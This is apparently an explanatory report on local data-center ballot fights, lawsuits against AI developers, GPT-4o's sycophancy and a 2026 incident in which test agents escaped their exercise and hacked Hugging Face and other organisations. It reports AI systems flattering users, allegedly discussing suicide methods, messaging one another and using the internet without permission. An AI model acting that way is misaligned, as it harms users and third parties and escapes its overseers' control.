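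The recalls may matter more in other towns than in the ones that held them. Arnold argued that members of Congress behave carefully when they expect a challenger to use their record against them. Voters in nearby Urbana also recalled their mayor, so officials elsewhere who consider approving a data center in an emergency session now have two examples of what can follow. Nobody has yet measured whether they have become more cautious.

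Urbana also found that resisting a developer can be expensive. Thor Equities, a real estate company, sued the city in June 2026 over a moratorium and zoning changes that the city introduced after the company proposed its site plan. The city could owe more than $100 million if it fights and loses. Thor has offered the city $50 million to settle and allow the project, and by early November the council had postponed its decision on the offer three times. Meanwhile, voters passed a ban on data centers above 7.5 megawatts, with 77% in favor. It is unclear how the ban will affect the lawsuit.

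### Harwood: 91 signatures, 105 votes

Voters sided with the industry on November 3 only in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people near Fargo. Applied Digital is building a $3 billion AI data center there. The company had first considered Fargo but objected to the city's fees, according to Fargo's mayor at the time, and abruptly switched to Harwood.

Harwood's mayor, Blake Hankey, signed a nondisclosure agreement with the company. Fargo was trying to annex the land, and Hankey told MPR News (2025) that if Fargo succeeded, Harwood could end up with "all the headaches and none of the benefit". The council approved the project in September 2025. Construction began three weeks after residents first heard about the project.

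Michael Swartz, a software developer who has lived in Harwood for nearly 20 years, started a group to give residents more say. Its proposal would have required independent reviews and public hearings for large industrial projects. The group needed 40 signatures and collected 91 in three days. But in November the measure lost 325 to 105, with only 14 more votes in favor than it had signatures. Signing a petition commits a person to very little, and some signers may have changed their minds or not voted.

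The measure offered voters little protection from the data center they already had, because it would have applied only to future projects (Digi24's *Singurul oraș din SUA care a spus „da” centrelor de date AI*, a Romanian summary of Business Insider's reporting). The town also had money at stake. Hankey expects the data center to bring in $1.65 million in taxes by 2028, about $2,000 per resident. A councilman warned that if the measure passed, Applied Digital might try to detach its site from the town, taking that revenue with it. The regional chamber of commerce claimed that the measure would cost taxpayers another $300,000 to $544,000 (Freedom Bunker's *Out Of 45 Data Center Votes Across America* (2026)).

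Swartz also blames the ballot wording. He told the reporters Thornton and Ford that with the language the town used, "even I would’ve voted no". So the result is weak evidence that Harwood residents like data centers. It is more consistent with self-interest, since a resident who disliked the project could still have wanted the tax revenue once construction was underway.

### Spending and official opposition

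Swartz paid for much of the Harwood campaign himself, and says the chamber of commerce answered each of his group's mailers with one of its own. In Trenton, a group with funding from the Ohio Chamber of Commerce and Prologis, which is building a data center there, campaigned against the proposed data center ban with canvassing, ads and yard signs. The city promised residents a year without its general fund property tax, a 30% discount at the YMCA and millions of dollars for schools. The ban still passed with 80% of the vote (WVXU's *Trenton votes to ban data centers* (2026)).

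Nationally, technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1, according to Data Center Resistance, a campaign group that Capital B quotes. The group has an interest in presenting its side as the underdog, and the figure doesn't fit Harwood's exchange of mailers. But if it is roughly right, the companies got very little for their money.

Official opposition doesn't explain the results either. Officials supported the projects in both Piqua and Harwood, and Piqua voters removed those officials. Harwood and Clarksville voted when construction had started and money was on its way, but work was underway in Piqua too. Harwood differed in two ways: it was so small that its share of the tax revenue was large for each resident, and it had a neighbor ready to take the project. With so few defeats to compare, it's hard to tell which of these factors mattered most.

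Volunteers can also wear out. Asked about trying again in Harwood, Swartz said, "I don't know how much more in the tank ..." More than half of the November measures began with citizens rather than elected officials, and each of those needed someone like him to do the work.

### How much construction residents have stopped

Opponents have stopped some large projects. Trenton's ban blocked the city's plan to annex land for a 1,000-megawatt Amazon data center. Other victories have been temporary. In Virginia, homeowners sued over the Prince William Digital Gateway, a plan for more than 30 data centers next to a national reserve. A judge voided its zoning in August 2025, but another ruling in October let construction resume while the case moved toward trial, WIRED reported.

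The best estimates of the national effect are in gigawatts (GW, or thousands of megawatts) of power that data centers can draw. All are small compared with the capacity companies are building.

| Source | What it examined | Capacity affected | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, October 2026 | More than 300 local moratoriums, plus New York State's | 2.3 GW delayed | 38 GW due in 2027 |
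| Cleanview, November 2026 | Local votes on November 3 | At least 1.6 to 1.9 GW | 56.7 GW under construction |
| Rystad Energy, November 2026 | Pauses on permits, mainly in Texas | 1 to 3 GW delayed | 121 GW expected in 2027–2030 |

SemiAnalysis, a research firm, checked the moratoriums project by project. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026) explains that a moratorium usually stops a town from accepting new applications but doesn't revoke old approvals. To delay a project, it has to cover the right land and be in force when the developer needs a permit. Michigan has 45 moratoriums that affect almost no planned capacity. In Brownsville, Texas, the city's moratorium doesn't apply to SpaceX's proposed site because the city had removed that land from its limits. A Pennsylvania township's moratorium did work, because the township acted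 before the developer NorthPoint had filed for its permit.

The hundreds of billions of dollars in disrupted projects that Data Center Watch counts are for announced projects that ran into trouble, and developers announce far more than they build. In *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026), Rystad Energy expects only 121 GW of the 300 GW announced for 2027–2030 to open in those years. A town can therefore defeat a project that might never have been built. Delays also have other causes. Rystad Energy expects slow construction to delay nearly a third of the capacity it forecasts for 2027 and 2028, far more than the pauses will.

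State law also protects many already approved projects through what lawyers call vested rights. Rystad Energy estimates that only 16% of the planned capacity it expects to be built still needs approval. New limits could even help companies that already have data centers, because they will face less new competition and may be able to charge higher rents, according to the National Law Review's article.

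Some opposition just moves a project elsewhere. Fargo's fees, for example, were part of the reason Applied Digital went to Harwood. Nieboer, an analyst at the energy research firm Enverus, expects developers to respond to the votes by pursuing more sites at once, since each is less likely to succeed. If so, a ban in one town will lead to more proposals in others.

State governments have much more power over data centers than towns do. After the November elections, nine states had a governor or governor-elect who had imposed or promised a pause on new data centers. Cleanview calculates that those states hold 41% of planned US capacity. Even so, Rystad Energy expects that if the pauses lasted an extra year, US data center capacity at the end of 2029 would be about 170 GW instead of 177 GW.

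Rystad Energy thinks new rules on who pays for the electricity grid will have a more lasting effect. From January 2027, Virginia will require large customers to commit to 14 years of payments and post collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt, or $150 million for a 100-megawatt data center. States with more than half of planned capacity already have similar rules. These rules address residents' complaint about bills, which a ban in one town can't do.

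### The industry's case against local vetoes

The industry argues that neighbors bear the noise of a data center while its benefits spread much further, so a town that considers only its own interests will refuse too often. This is a collective action problem in reverse, because if every town refuses and hopes that another will accept, the country could end up with too few data centers.

Virginia's legislative audit commission estimated that the data center industry contributes 74,000 jobs and $9.1 billion a year to the state's economy. Critics of New York's one-year moratorium warn that such investment will go to states with fewer restrictions (Getlen (2026), in *New York’s Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses*). The Ohio Chamber of Commerce's research foundation estimates that past and planned data center investment in Ohio will total $40 billion through 2030. Contractors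 also depend on the work. In one US builders' association, 42% of members with more than $100 million in annual revenue have data center contracts (EC&M's *The Rising Challenge of Moratoriums on Data Center Construction and Industry Adaptation* (2026)).

These figures are reasons to take the argument seriously, but they don't measure the cost of a local veto, because if a data center moves from New York to Texas, Texas gains most of what New York loses. The Virginia commission also warned that rising demand from data centers would probably increase electricity costs for other customers. If a project is worth as much as developers say, they can offer neighbors a share, as Thor did in Urbana. Trenton's voters turned down such an offer, perhaps because it was too small or they didn't trust it.

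The cost of a delay depends heavily on when it happens. Nieboer's firm estimates that a year's delay costs less than $1 million per megawatt before construction starts, but $8.4 million to $14.7 million once the hardware has arrived. For a 100-megawatt data center, that is less than $100 million compared with $840 million to $1.47 billion. A delay from an early public hearing is therefore much cheaper than one from a late lawsuit, so developers who keep their plans secret risk their own money as well as the town's goodwill.

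### Local data centers and the pace of AI

The November measures dealt mainly with power demand, the size of sites, residents' say in approvals, tax incentives and timing. None of this governs how a company trains an AI model, tests it or decides to release it. A 25-megawatt limit applies equally to a data center that trains a dangerous model and one that streams films. Angela Huffman, an organizer against data centers in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, where voters passed a ban, says she doesn't oppose AI in general (WOWO (2026)).

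Some opponents also worry about AI's threat to jobs, which *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance* (Denning, 2026) lists among their reasons alongside power bills, land and water. Bans could in principle also slow AI by making computing power scarce, but there is little sign of that yet. SemiAnalysis expects 38 GW of US capacity in 2027, more than double the 2026 figure.

In a Quinnipiac University poll in September 2026, 72% of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community. In an AP-NORC poll the following month, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast. Many people must hold both views. But opposition to data centers has led to hundreds of local groups, dozens of ballot measures and the recall of four officials in two Ohio cities, while people concerned about the pace of AI have no comparable way to act locally.

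Campaigners are trying to connect opposition to data centers with concern about AI. After the midterms, the Guardrails Alliance, a political fundraising group allied with the Democrats, sent every Democratic office in Congress a memo on how to "channel anxieties about AI and data centers", Heatmap reported. The group has a harder job than the organizers in Piqua. Residents near a proposed data center know where it will be, when the hearing is and which officials will vote. But someone who thinks AI is moving too fast has to influence Congress or a company in another state, and would share any benefit with everyone who did nothing.

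## Authors and families suing AI developers over their own losses

A novelist whose books an AI developer copied without permission can sue the developer, and so can parents whose son died by suicide after months of conversations with its chatbot. A voter who thinks AI is moving too fast has no such loss to show a court. But the novelist may have lost only a few dollars, too little to justify a lawsuit. The parents have reason enough to sue, but they must prove that the chatbot contributed to the death.

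### How small claims became worth $1.5 billion

In 2024 the writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in federal court in San Francisco, accusing it of training Claude on pirated copies of their books. If Anthropic had bought a copy instead, the author might have earned a $2 royalty, so an author who wanted that money was in the same position as the customers with the $2 charge.

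Under US copyright law, the owner of a registered work can instead claim statutory damages, a sum within a range that Congress has set, without proving any loss. The minimum is $750 per work, which is 375 times the lost royalty, and the maximum is $30,000, or $150,000 if the infringement was willful.

But a federal lawsuit costs more than $750, so the three writers brought a class action. Other authors with the same kind of claim were included automatically unless they opted out. Even an author who had never heard of the lawsuit added at least $750 to what Anthropic might owe, so free riding didn't weaken the case.

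*Judge Approves Historic $1.5 Billion Anthropic AI Copyright Settlement* (Leong, 2026) reports that the settlement eventually covered more than 480,000 works. Damages of $750 per work would have cost Anthropic $360 million, and damages of $150,000 per work would have cost it $72 billion. The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* puts the potential damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars, presumably because it counts more works than the final list did. A company that could owe so much has a strong reason to settle, even if it thinks the worst outcome is unlikely.

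A class action still needs a few people to volunteer their time. In NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (2026), Graeber describes two years of travel, discussions and "a lot of jobs passed up". He is entitled to about $6,200 for his two books, and authors have to split such payments with their publishers. "I'm much poorer for this settlement, ironically," he said, though he was proud that the authors had held together. The lawsuit made financial sense for the class and its lawyers, but Graeber needed a motive besides his own share.

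### Lawful training and an unlawful library

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on the books was fair use, a doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's consent. But he found that Anthropic had violated the authors' rights by saving more than 7 million pirated books in a "central library" that it would not necessarily use for training. A trial to set damages was due that December, but Anthropic agreed in the summer to pay $1.5 billion to settle, the largest known copyright recovery in US history. It must also destroy the pirated files.

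The settlement pays about $3,100 per work, roughly four times the legal minimum and 2% of the maximum. It should discourage piracy, because buying 7 million books at $20 each would have cost $140 million, less than a tenth of the settlement.

The settlement, which is the response in the monitoring chain, addressed how Anthropic obtained books but does nothing to discourage training on books that a developer has bought. Bartz objects that companies are using her work to build a competitor, which "is being used to essentially try to put us out of a job". A developer can still do that with books it has bought.

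Anthropic's lawyer says the fair use ruling "remains the law today", but a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts. NPR reports that Meta won a similar case because the authors offered no evidence that its use of their books affected the market for them. Authors with better evidence might win such cases.

### Paying the lawyers

Nobody would have brought the case without the prospect of a large fee, but every dollar that goes to the lawyers comes out of the authors' settlement. The lawyers first asked for 25% of the money, or $375 million, then lowered their request to 12.5% after both judges on the case expressed concern. Judge Araceli Martinez-Olguin awarded them about $101.5 million, or 7%, when she gave the settlement final approval on July 20, 2026.

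US judges often compare a percentage fee with what the lawyers would have earned at hourly rates. Legal Newsline's *Judge gives final nod to $1.5B Anthropic settlement; Lawyers’ fees cut again* reports that Martinez-Olguin found the ratio for the 12.5% request far outside the reasonable range for such large cases. Both judges also objected that the two lead firms had arranged to share the fee with three others without asking the court. Two of the excluded firms have appealed (Berg, 2026, *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*).

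The $101.5 million fee award works out at about $211 per work. No lawyer would sue Anthropic for $211, but many would for the full award. If judges cut fees much further, authors would keep more of this settlement, but lawyers might not bring similar cases in future.

Martinez-Olguin rejected objections that the settlement was too small, and more than 91% of the authors and publishers it covers have claimed their share. Some others opted out and are suing Anthropic separately. Under a court-approved notice, the first payments were due by November 15 (PayAuthors, *Bartz v. Anthropic settlement*, 2026). That day, a class member's blog post gave a new date of November 23 for books whose owners agree on how to split the money (Powers, *Anthropic Settlement*, 2026). Payments for disputed books will take longer.

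### From Garcia to Raine

Edelson PC, one of the three firms that the judges excluded from the fee for the authors' lawyers, also leads many of the lawsuits over deaths allegedly linked to chatbots. The first prominent case of this kind was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide.

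In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let Garcia pursue claims that the chatbot was defectively designed and that the company had failed to warn users. Such claims normally apply to products, not services, so companies have reason to call a chatbot a service. According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), the judge treated the chatbot as a product for these claims and was not prepared to hold that the First Amendment protected its output as speech. According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, however, the ruling left open whether the chatbot was a product. The case settled before the court decided whether the company was liable.

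Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, that April. Adam had begun using ChatGPT for schoolwork. His parents allege that it became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and discussed methods of suicide with him.

The family later accused OpenAI of intentional misconduct. To support this, Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* compares successive versions of the guidelines that OpenAI gave ChatGPT:

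- From 2022, ChatGPT was to refuse outright when a user asked about self-harm.
- On May 8, 2024, five days before launching the model GPT-4o, OpenAI told it to give such users space to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". It was also not to encourage or enable self-harm.
- On February 12, 2025, OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told ChatGPT to "take extra care in risky situations".

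OpenAI publishes its guidelines, so anyone could have compared the recent versions. The Raines' lawyers had a reason to, much as Epichares in Athens had a reason to research his father's enemy.

The complaint also contains evidence that outsiders could not have seen. Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April, and messages with self-harm language increased tenfold. His parents attribute this to the February change in guidelines. The timing fits, but Adam might have written more as his despair deepened even if the guidelines had not changed.

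OpenAI offered its condolences and, DW reported, hinted that its safeguards do not always work well. In court, it blamed Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use" and other improper use of ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI defends ChatGPT in lawsuit over U.S. teen's death*. TIME explains that to prove intentional misconduct, the family must show that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them.

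### More plaintiffs, and victims who never used ChatGPT

In November 2025 users and families filed seven more suits against OpenAI. In *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*, Batt and Dinçer (2025) thought these might grow into a mass action. Five of the eight cases, including the Raines', concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48 (listed in *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). In February 2026 a California court assigned twelve such cases to one judge.

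One judge can settle questions that the families' cases share, such as whether ChatGPT is a product, but each family keeps its own claim instead of joining a class action. A class action suited the authors suing Anthropic because the company copied all their books in much the same way, whereas ChatGPT's part in a death depends on one person's history and conversations. The families can sue without a class because each has a large stake in its own case.

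Some victims had never used the chatbot. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Their estates allege that ChatGPT had confirmed his delusion that she was spying on him. OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss the suit by Soelberg's estate because his mother's estate already had a similar suit in state court. In April 2026 the judge let both continue, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

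The largest group of such victims is from Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed two relatives at home and six people at a school, then died by suicide. OpenAI disclosed after the shooting that it had banned the killer's ChatGPT account in June 2025. OpenAI had considered telling the police, but decided the account did not show an imminent and credible threat. The killer had got around the ban with a second account.

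CBS News' *OpenAI sued by families of school shooting victims in Canada's Tumbler Ridge* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for not alerting the police. Seven families sued in California the following week. They allege that OpenAI employees had urged managers to call the Canadian police, and that managers refused in order to protect the company's reputation.

One mother first sued in British Columbia, then dropped that case to join the other families suing in California. *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims’ families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (CityNews, 2026) reports that their lawyers prefer California because Canadian law caps damages for pain and suffering at about C$470,000, and in British Columbia the relatives of a killed child usually can't recover anything. In California, the lawyer Jay Edelson expects to ask a jury for at least a billion US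 dollars. Limits on damages save a country's companies money, but they also leave bereaved families with little means to pay for an investigation.

Another 30 plaintiffs joined in September 2026, bringing the total to 37. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation and said the province intended to join the litigation (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)). In November, OpenAI told the court that it should not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about a patient's credible threats (Field's *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (2026)). OpenAI's position has some merit, because reporting every alarming conversation would expose many harmless people to the police, and some people in distress might stop asking for help.

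### Did the lawsuits cause the changes that followed?

Companies, legislatures and state governments all took steps to protect chatbot users after the first families sued.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character Technologies |
| Early August 2025 | OpenAI adds reminders to take a break from ChatGPT |
| August 26, 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI |
| Late September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls |
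| October 2025 | California enacts a law on companion chatbots |
| November 2025 | Users and families file seven more suits |
| April 2026 | Seven Tumbler Ridge families sue in California |
| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI |
| October 2026 | Eight more states sue OpenAI |

The order of events suggests that the lawsuits prompted some of OpenAI's changes, but doesn't prove it. OpenAI introduced the break reminders three weeks before the Raines sued, so it was already changing ChatGPT. It introduced the parental controls five weeks after they sued, when the case was in the news, but may have started work on them before the lawsuit. When the seven Tumbler Ridge families sued, OpenAI said it had already improved how it assesses threats and detects banned users who return. It had discussed those changes with Canadian officials, whose anger may have mattered as much as the prospect of a lawsuit.

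The link to legislation is somewhat clearer, because some of the same parents campaigned for it. Garcia supported the California bill, which a state senator introduced three months after she sued. She and Matthew Raine also testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025. The California law requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind minors regularly that they are talking to a machine. It lets an injured user sue for at least $1,000 per violation, which helps people with small claims in the same way that copyright law helped the authors. But New York enacted its own companion chatbot law months before the Raines sued, so their case did not prompt that law.

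On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, accusing the company of hiding ChatGPT's risks and deceiving users about its safety (WUSF's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026)). The state had its own source of evidence, a criminal investigation that Florida prosecutors opened after reading conversations between ChatGPT and a man who shot people at Florida State University in April 2025, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. OpenAI denies any connection between its products and the shooting. In September, the state also asked the court to restrain OpenAI's development work (Rohrer's *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (2026)).

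On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Their complaints refer to the families' wrongful-death cases (Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*). This is the best evidence that private suits helped bring about public ones. The states also had political reasons to act, since all eight elect their attorneys general and the November elections were three weeks away. When asked about waiting for federal legislation, Kansas Attorney General Kris Kobach replied, "We are not going to hold our breath" (The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*).

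While a family sues over one death, the states are suing under consumer protection law over how OpenAI designed and marketed ChatGPT for all its users. They also want the court to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values (Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026)). No family had suffered a loss from a self-improving model, so this demand goes well beyond the families' earlier grievances. It is unclear whether a state judge will grant it in a case about misleading consumers.

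OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections, and says it will work with states on "realistic" policies for the whole industry.

### Customers don't complain about errors they like

People sue or complain only when they feel wronged, so clients of a benefits agency protest wrongful refusals but not wrongful payments. *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) shows how this affects the officials who make the decisions.

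In the model, an official decides whether to give a customer a benefit. The customer knows whether he is eligible but wants the benefit either way. The official has only imperfect evidence of his eligibility. A supervisor investigates some cases, reverses any mistake and penalizes the official for it. The customer doesn't complain about a correct refusal, because an investigation would confirm it.

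Suppose the official is 80% sure that an applicant is ineligible. The supervisor investigates every complaint and nothing else, and the penalty for a mistake is $1,000. If the official refuses, there is a 20% chance that she is wrong and the applicant complains, so refusing costs her $200 on average. She therefore approves the application, even though she thinks it should fail, because nobody will complain and she will pay no penalty.

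The supervisor can correct this by checking some approvals that nobody has complained about. If he checks a quarter of them, approving also costs her $200 on average (80% × 25% × $1,000), and she no longer gains by giving in. More generally, write q for her confidence that the applicant is ineligible, r for the share of complaints that the supervisor investigates and s for the share of approvals that he checks. She will refuse honestly only if

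q × s ≥ (1 − q) × r

The supervisor can meet this condition by checking more approvals or by investigating fewer complaints. The official can also wait for better evidence; at 95% confidence, the supervisor needs to check only about 5% of approvals. Prendergast therefore predicts that a well-run agency of this kind will ignore some valid complaints, inspect cases that look fine and take a long time to decide, all of which the public regards as signs of a badly run agency.

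Chicago Booth's *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective* describes Prendergast's evidence from the Los Angeles police. The department had investigated 50% to 70% of complaints against officers, but from 1998 it investigated all of them and punished officers more severely. Complaints rose from 1,912 in 1997 to 5,280 in 1999. Narcotics arrests fell by half between 1998 and 2001, and officers began to "drive and wave", Prendergast's term for staying in the car instead of confronting suspects. This fits the model, since drug dealers have no reason to complain about not being arrested. But the evidence compares one city before and after the change, and crime and policing also change for other reasons. Shootings by officers fell by 45% in 1998, so some of the change in policing may have been an improvement.

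Prendergast (2002) points out in *Consumers and Agency Problems* that complaints work much better when the customer and the supervisor want the same thing. This is only partly true of chatbot users. A programmer wants code that runs and will object if it doesn't, but someone who asks whether a business plan is brilliant may prefer to hear that it is.

### Users for and against GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o much more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models to produce answers that score highly on several measures, and it had added a new one, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer, so the ratings probably made the model more agreeable.

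The company's checks before release had a similar bias. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and followed the users. It later called this "the wrong call". Like Prendergast's official, who gives in because she fears complaints, OpenAI gave its customers too much of what they liked, but it did so while trying to learn from them.

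Prendergast's argument doesn't fit the next few days so well. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, and by Sunday, partly because of feedback from users, it could see the model was misbehaving. It began withdrawing the update on Monday. So some customers did complain about being pleased too much. Those who wanted useful answers had an interest in accuracy, unlike a welfare applicant who receives an undeserved payment, and they could see that the praise was absurd. A user whose delusion the chatbot had just confirmed was much less likely to object.

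By contrast, many users campaigned to keep GPT-4o in August 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. They protested within hours under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the campaign to keep GPT-4o. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. One user called it "my safe haven". Others objected mainly to losing the choice of which model to use. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examined a much larger set of posts and put about 11% under petitions and other collective action, and 10% under users' rights and AI governance. Posting takes almost no effort, and the people who felt they had lost a friend had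 a strong personal stake, so they found it easy to organize.

Customers who liked GPT-4o defended it, roughly as Prendergast would predict. Less than three weeks after OpenAI removed the model and then brought it back, the Raines sued over its conversations with their son. In the worst cases, the users with the most reason to complain had died and could not speak for themselves the way satisfied users could.

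The campaign is imperfect evidence for the argument. The posts Lai studied came from only 381 accounts, a tiny and unusually committed fraction of ChatGPT's users. People could also want GPT-4o back without wanting flattery, since some missed its creativity or had built their work around it. Many may have been right that the model was good for them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher's more worrying interpretation, that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026 despite the campaign.

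If users won't report errors they enjoy, someone else has to look for them. After the April episode, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat it as a reason to block a launch. These tests resemble the supervisor's checks on approvals that nobody has complained about. But OpenAI runs the tests itself, and outsiders who wanted to check satisfied users' conversations would have to read many private chats.

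### What stays out of public view

Families can examine a relative's conversations after a death. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son, Mathias, died in Lebanon, found the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" 32 times in three of his son's ChatGPT sessions. The families in Tumbler Ridge had no such access to the killer's chats. When they sued, the public knew little about those chats, and OpenAI had debated in private whether to call the police. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over such records, but the public learns what they contain only if they appear in a filing or at a trial.

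Garcia's case against Character Technologies settled before a jury could hear evidence about how the company designed its chatbot, and the parties did not announce the terms. She may have been right to settle, since a trial is slow and painful and she could have lost. But the settlement left other parents without a verdict to cite or a public finding about the design. Demosthenes objected to the victims who settled with Meidias for the same reason. The authors' settlement was more open, because a judge has to approve a class settlement in public and hear objections to it.

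Arbitration clauses keep some disputes out of court. A user who accepts one agrees to take complaints to a private arbitrator, without a jury and usually alone. Companies can't always enforce these clauses. Microsoft failed to force a group of ChatGPT users into arbitration over its cloud-computing deal with OpenAI, though it persuaded the judge to dismiss their antitrust claim (Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*). The clauses are also a poor defense against people who never agreed to them, such as novelists and the victims of a shooting. They work best against ordinary customers with small losses, who most need a class action.

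Even the cases that stay in court move slowly compared with how quickly the products they concern change. The Raines sued in August 2025. On December 1, 2026, more than nine months after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, the families in San Francisco were still finding out whether the law could hold the company responsible.

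## Who noticed when AI agents escaped from tests in 2026

The families who sued OpenAI knew that they had lost someone, but a company may not notice that its customer database has been copied, because the original is still there. In 2026, AI agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, using software and often the internet) intruded into the systems of several organizations. OpenAI and Anthropic had been testing or training the agents, which should have stayed inside the exercise. Both companies later published dates, so we can check whether the people affected noticed.

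### Hugging Face finds an intruder

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's agents broke into its systems on Saturday, July 11, and stayed until July 13. They were apparently looking for the answers to a hacking test OpenAI had given them.

According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face caught the intrusion with its own monitoring software, which uses AI to separate real threats from the daily noise in its records. The company removed the intruder, reported the attack to law enforcement and told the public on July 16. It had also used AI to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of days. The analysis showed that an AI agent system had carried out the attack, but not whose system it was. Hugging Face thought the agents might be running on a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or on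 a freely downloadable model that had none.

OpenAI announced five days later that the agents were its own. Reuters' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, which relies largely on unnamed people familiar with the investigation, says OpenAI realized this only after Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI staff found clues in the company's logs over the weekend of July 18 and 19. Hugging Face had already called the FBI by the time OpenAI alerted it. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when Reuters asked what they were.

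OpenAI's dates are close to those of Reuters. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Its longer account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), dates the alert to July 19 and the discovery of the link to Hugging Face to July 20. The alert concerned a break-in at OpenAI itself, where the same agents had been getting into internal systems since July 13. So OpenAI did discover the damage to its own systems, but this was separate from the damage to Hugging Face.

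The programmer Simon Willison wrote up OpenAI's security conference talk about the incident in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). In his account, OpenAI asked Hugging Face on July 20 to cancel some login credentials it had found in its investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already canceled them because the intruder had used them, which is how OpenAI learned it was responsible. Reuters' sources say the two companies first spoke around July 20, but according to the talk, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 16 to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI.

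People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before July 11. In late May, a team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but on-call staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On July 5, OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage, but the staff handling it didn't know how important the earlier messages were. The tests resumed within days. OpenAI now says some of these signals should have triggered an earlier response.

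### Six incidents compared

Each delay in the table runs from the start of the incident. "Cause known" means that somebody, inside or outside the developer, knew whose agents were responsible.

| Affected party | Began | Who noticed first | Delay before cause known | Delay before disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11 | Hugging Face | 9 days | 5 days for the intrusion, 10 for OpenAI's role |
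| Account holders on four other online services | July | OpenAI, in its review | Under 3 weeks | Under 3 weeks |
| Three organizations breached by Anthropic's models | April onward | Anthropic | About 3 months for the earliest | About 3 months for the earliest |
| DseWiki, a German programming site | May | The site's moderator, who took it for spam | Disputed | More than 3 months |
| More than ten other websites | May to July | Outside researchers, as far as is known | Up to 4 months, and some remain untraced | Up to 4 months |
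| Philadelphia police | July 18 | The tip website, which marked it as spam | About 10 weeks | About 12 weeks |

Hugging Face is the only victim in the table known to have recognized that it was under attack. Two others noticed something odd but dismissed it as spam, and none of the victims found out on their own which company was responsible.

The table leaves out every incident that nobody noticed, and any that a developer noticed and kept to itself. Victims missed all the unnoticed incidents, so including those would make the victims' record look worse. But the table may also leave out some victims who did notice, such as a company that detected an agent's intrusion, blamed an ordinary hacker and told nobody. So the table can't show what share of victims notice an intrusion, only some of the ways they fail to.

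### Skill, stake and visible damage

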